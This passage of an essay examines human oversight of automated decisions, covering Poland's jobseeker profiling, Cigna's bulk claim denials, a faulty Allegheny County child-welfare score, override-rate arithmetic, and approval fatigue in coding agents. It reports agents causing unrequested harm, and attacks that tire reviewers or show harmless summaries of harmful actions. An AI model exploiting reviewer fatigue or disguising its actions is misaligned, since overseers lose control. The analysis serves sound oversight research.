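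Poland's state audit office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group, a pattern that a clerk handling one person at a time could easily miss. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, but its reason was that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

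### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed off the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to sign off 50 denials at once, without opening the patients' files.

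Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It described the system as a way to pay routine claims faster by automatically approving those with the right codes. When patients sued later that year, Cigna added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care, and that patients can appeal. It has also said that PXDX does not use AI.

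Paying matching claims automatically is sensible, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. A patient who has already had the treatment can still receive a bill for it. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the lawsuit go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

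If PXDX is as simple as Cigna describes, anyone could explain its output by saying that the code isn't on the list for that diagnosis. The Polish scoring rules were simple too, although the campaign group Panoptykon had to go to court before it could publish them. Both systems were far easier to explain than a neural network, yet the human reviews were weak. Replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one therefore won't produce real review if reviewers don't have time to read the file.

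### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

Reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 based on how likely a child is to be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

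A technical fault made database queries return zeros for some inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too low or too high, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each report should have had. They then analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

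Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score called for supervisory approval. They also used other information. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The displayed scores were similar, so staff must have responded to something else. Their suspicions were often well founded, since more than half of the underscored reports they investigated led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

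Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault. They rejected wrong flags more often than flags in general, but most wrong flags still led to an investigation. Some of these investigations may have been justified, because even the correct score is only a prediction. Still, errors in this direction matter to insurers, because a fraud score that is too high also exposes people to undeserved suspicion.

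The hotline staff had several advantages. They knew what the caller had said, and they had time to look up a family's history in the county's own records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the county didn't expect them to follow the score every time. Even for the highest scores, a supervisor could approve a decision not to investigate.

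The tool showed staff only a score, with no explanation and none of the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but might also have led them to rely on that summary instead of checking the original records.

This is strong evidence that people can correct an opaque system's errors if they can check the facts independently. It doesn't show which of the advantages mattered most, because the researchers couldn't vary them. Staff hired after the tool's launch might also do worse because they have never made the decisions without it. The insurer's closest equivalent to the county's records is the plumber's report and a telephone. A specialist who sees only the 91% and the data the model used is likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

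### What an override rate can't show

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 98% of the time, so that 20 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. A perfect reviewer would override exactly those 20, but a reviewer who rejected 20 at random without reading any would have the same override rate of 2%.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right outputs changed to wrong | Errors left |
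|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Right about half of the overrides | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clicks at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 39.2 on average |

With yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer whose overrides are right half the time leaves the number of errors unchanged after 1,000 paid reviews. The reviewer who clicks at random almost doubles the number of errors.

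A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If specialists overrode 6% of the fraud model's outputs last year and 2% this year, the model may have improved or the specialists may have stopped reading its outputs.

The override rate is more informative if the organisation has an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong, because each override can correct at most one error. If audits show that 5% of the outputs reaching reviewers are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they are correcting at most a fifth of the errors. By the same reasoning, if the Polish system put even one person in 20 in the wrong group, clerks openly corrected less than a fifth of the mistakes.

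An insurer that sends only doubtful claims to its specialists should expect them to disagree with the model often. If the model is right on 80% of those claims and the specialists override it on 2%, they catch at most a tenth of its errors.

### Measuring the review itself

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but it is mainly useful for detecting reviews that were too short. An average of 1.2 seconds is not enough to read a medical file. Even an average of 20 minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it, since a specialist may have left the file open while doing something else. The right minimum also depends on the task, as the radiologists in the German screening study read many mammograms in under 20 seconds.

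Changes in review time can reveal more than averages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers take longer over more complex material, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. The insurer could record whether a specialist opened the plumber's report before refusing the claim.

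The most direct measure is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Organisations can measure this with planted cases or real faults, as Allegheny County did with the latter. If the insurer finds that a data feed sent the fraud model the wrong policy dates for three weeks, it should save the records from those weeks before it repairs anything. It can then recalculate the scores with the correct dates and compare how specialists handled the wrong scores with how they handled the right ones. Appeals are a poorer source of evidence. ProPublica reported that when Cigna planned to add one test to PXDX, it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

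Recorded reasons help others examine a decision if the reasons are specific enough to check. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a reviewer who only has to approve or reject an output can do so without understanding it. The paper cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently by race for defendants with identical risk scores. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers analysed many cases together.

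Lumbroso proposes that every important choice should come with a condition that would have reversed it. The specialist might write: "Refused because the invoice is dated two weeks before the leak; would pay if the plumber confirms a typing error." A colleague can test that reason by ringing the plumber, whereas "Refused, high fraud score" leaves only the score to test. A specialist could still invent a condition, but a check might expose it. The paper's examples come from its author's software projects, so they illustrate the idea but don't show that it improves decisions.

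All these measures involve watching employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data for performance evaluation, and that people may adapt to whatever is measured. If the insurer rewards specialists for a higher override rate, it will get more overrides, including bad ones. Specialists would be less tempted to change their decisions to improve their numbers if the insurer used the measures to adjust caseloads and screens instead of ranking individuals.

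### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission before some of these steps. A claims specialist reviews perhaps ten files a day, but a programmer working with an agent may get dozens or hundreds of requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command.

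Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command they were shown. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, which checks each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it allowed. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through and behaved the same way, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

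Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the test conditions may have made people seem worse at reviewing than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files an agent is about to delete. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different work. The steep fall in attention within a session is harder to attribute to the test conditions, and it fits what Anthropic and others call approval fatigue.

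People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Even so, a person can understand a plan and has a reason to care about it, which is often not true of a single command.

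Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight took place before the agent acted. The developers set limits on the agent and worked on plans with it beforehand, then watched it run and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts when the agent's code was hard to review, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. People with less experience may find oversight harder.

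Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let agents do the work get less practice at it, so they become less able to spot mistakes. Bainbridge described the same irony in earlier automation. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, some of them small or only indirectly about oversight, so the long-term loss of skill among people who supervise agents is plausible but not yet well measured.

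A second danger is that developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could make the agent's summaries more confident and easier to skim, and users would then check even less. An insurer that retrained its fraud model on its specialists' decisions would run a similar risk.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They accept that better tools and explanations are part of the solution, but point out that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

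One remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approving every action is already under strain, and that Microsoft favours sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. This is another review threshold and has the same weakness, because no one reviews an action that the system wrongly classifies as safe. The report also describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

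### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), an influential criticism of human oversight as a safeguard. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that the policies are all based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggests that people can't.

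Green argues that such policies therefore do harm as well as fail to help. They legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer concerns about a tool's errors or bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. They also shift blame. If a job centre puts someone in the wrong category, the clerk who accepted it seems responsible, although the ministry chose the system and the clerk had neither the time nor the security to challenge it. Similarly, the insurer could blame the specialist named on the water-damage refusal rather than the manager who bought the model.

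Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had been able to review that justification and a democratic process had approved it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in some important cases. They think the better question is when oversight works. The Allegheny County case supports their view, because staff there did what Green doubts people can do. But the county got this evidence by accident, after the tool was already affecting families, and Green wants evidence before a tool affects anyone.

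Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that reviewers' ability to oversee a system depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks objects to treating oversight as an interaction between one person and one machine. For instance, an AI output that looks certain may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. This supports Green's attention to institutions but suggests that approval before launch isn't enough, because those relationships can weaken afterwards.

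Green's proposal also has practical difficulties, including the cost of testing oversight, which worried Langer and colleagues. Public approval makes sense for a government agency but not for a private insurer's fraud model. The insurer's supervisor could still ask for evidence that specialists catch errors, the central part of Green's proposal, before accepting human review as compensation for a missing explanation. The IAIS guidance on compensating for unexplainable systems doesn't currently require such evidence.

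### Giving reviewers the means to disagree

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the intention to do the job properly. A reviewer's job title is weak evidence that these conditions hold. Polish clerks had the formal power but too little time, and they had reason to fear using it. Cigna's doctors had the medical training, but if the reporting is right, they made decisions without the information in the patients' files.

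Caseload is the easiest condition to check. Suppose the insurer's ten specialists each have seven hours a day for reviews and work 20 days a month. Together they have 1,400 hours a month, or 42 minutes per claim if they receive 2,000 claims. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, they can handle 2,800. After a bad storm the model might send them 4,000, which would leave 21 minutes per claim, and the insurer could still report that a person had reviewed every one.

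The insurer should therefore decide in advance what happens above 2,800. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important tasks or add reviewers. The insurer could bring in outside specialists or pay small claims without review. Both options cost money, but the insurer also spends money on reviews that nobody has time to do. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, which matter most where requests arrive in a constant stream.

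The Allegheny staff had learned their job without the tool, but in ten years the insurer may have no specialists who have ever judged a claim without a fraud score. To maintain their skill, the insurer could have new recruits work without scores for their first few months and give everyone some unscored claims after that. Decisions on unscored claims would also show how accurate the specialists are on their own, which the insurer needs to know to set its review threshold.

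Reviewers need authority they can use in practice. Having to justify every disagreement to a manager makes it easier to agree. But Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and staff still declined to investigate a third of the reports concerned, so an approval step needn't prevent overrides if supervisors are willing to approve them. The insurer could also require a second signature when a specialist agrees with a high score and refuses a large claim. Courts and regulators in Europe look for this kind of authority when they decide whether human involvement counts.

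Penalties for disagreeing can be hard to see because they don't have to be written into any rule. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when an output is approved. An insurer that pays specialists a bonus for fraud savings goes against both recommendations.

Even without a bonus, specialists can learn that it is safer to agree with the AI. If a specialist pays the water-damage claim despite the 91% and the plumber's report turns out to be forged, the insurer has a record of the loss and who approved it, and the specialist has to explain the decision. If the specialist refuses an honest claim, the insurer may never find out and may even count the refusal as a success. To correct this, the insurer has to investigate a random sample of refusals as thoroughly as it investigates payments that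 went wrong. It should judge specialists by what they could have known from the file, so that someone who rang the plumber and got a convincing answer isn't punished for being deceived.
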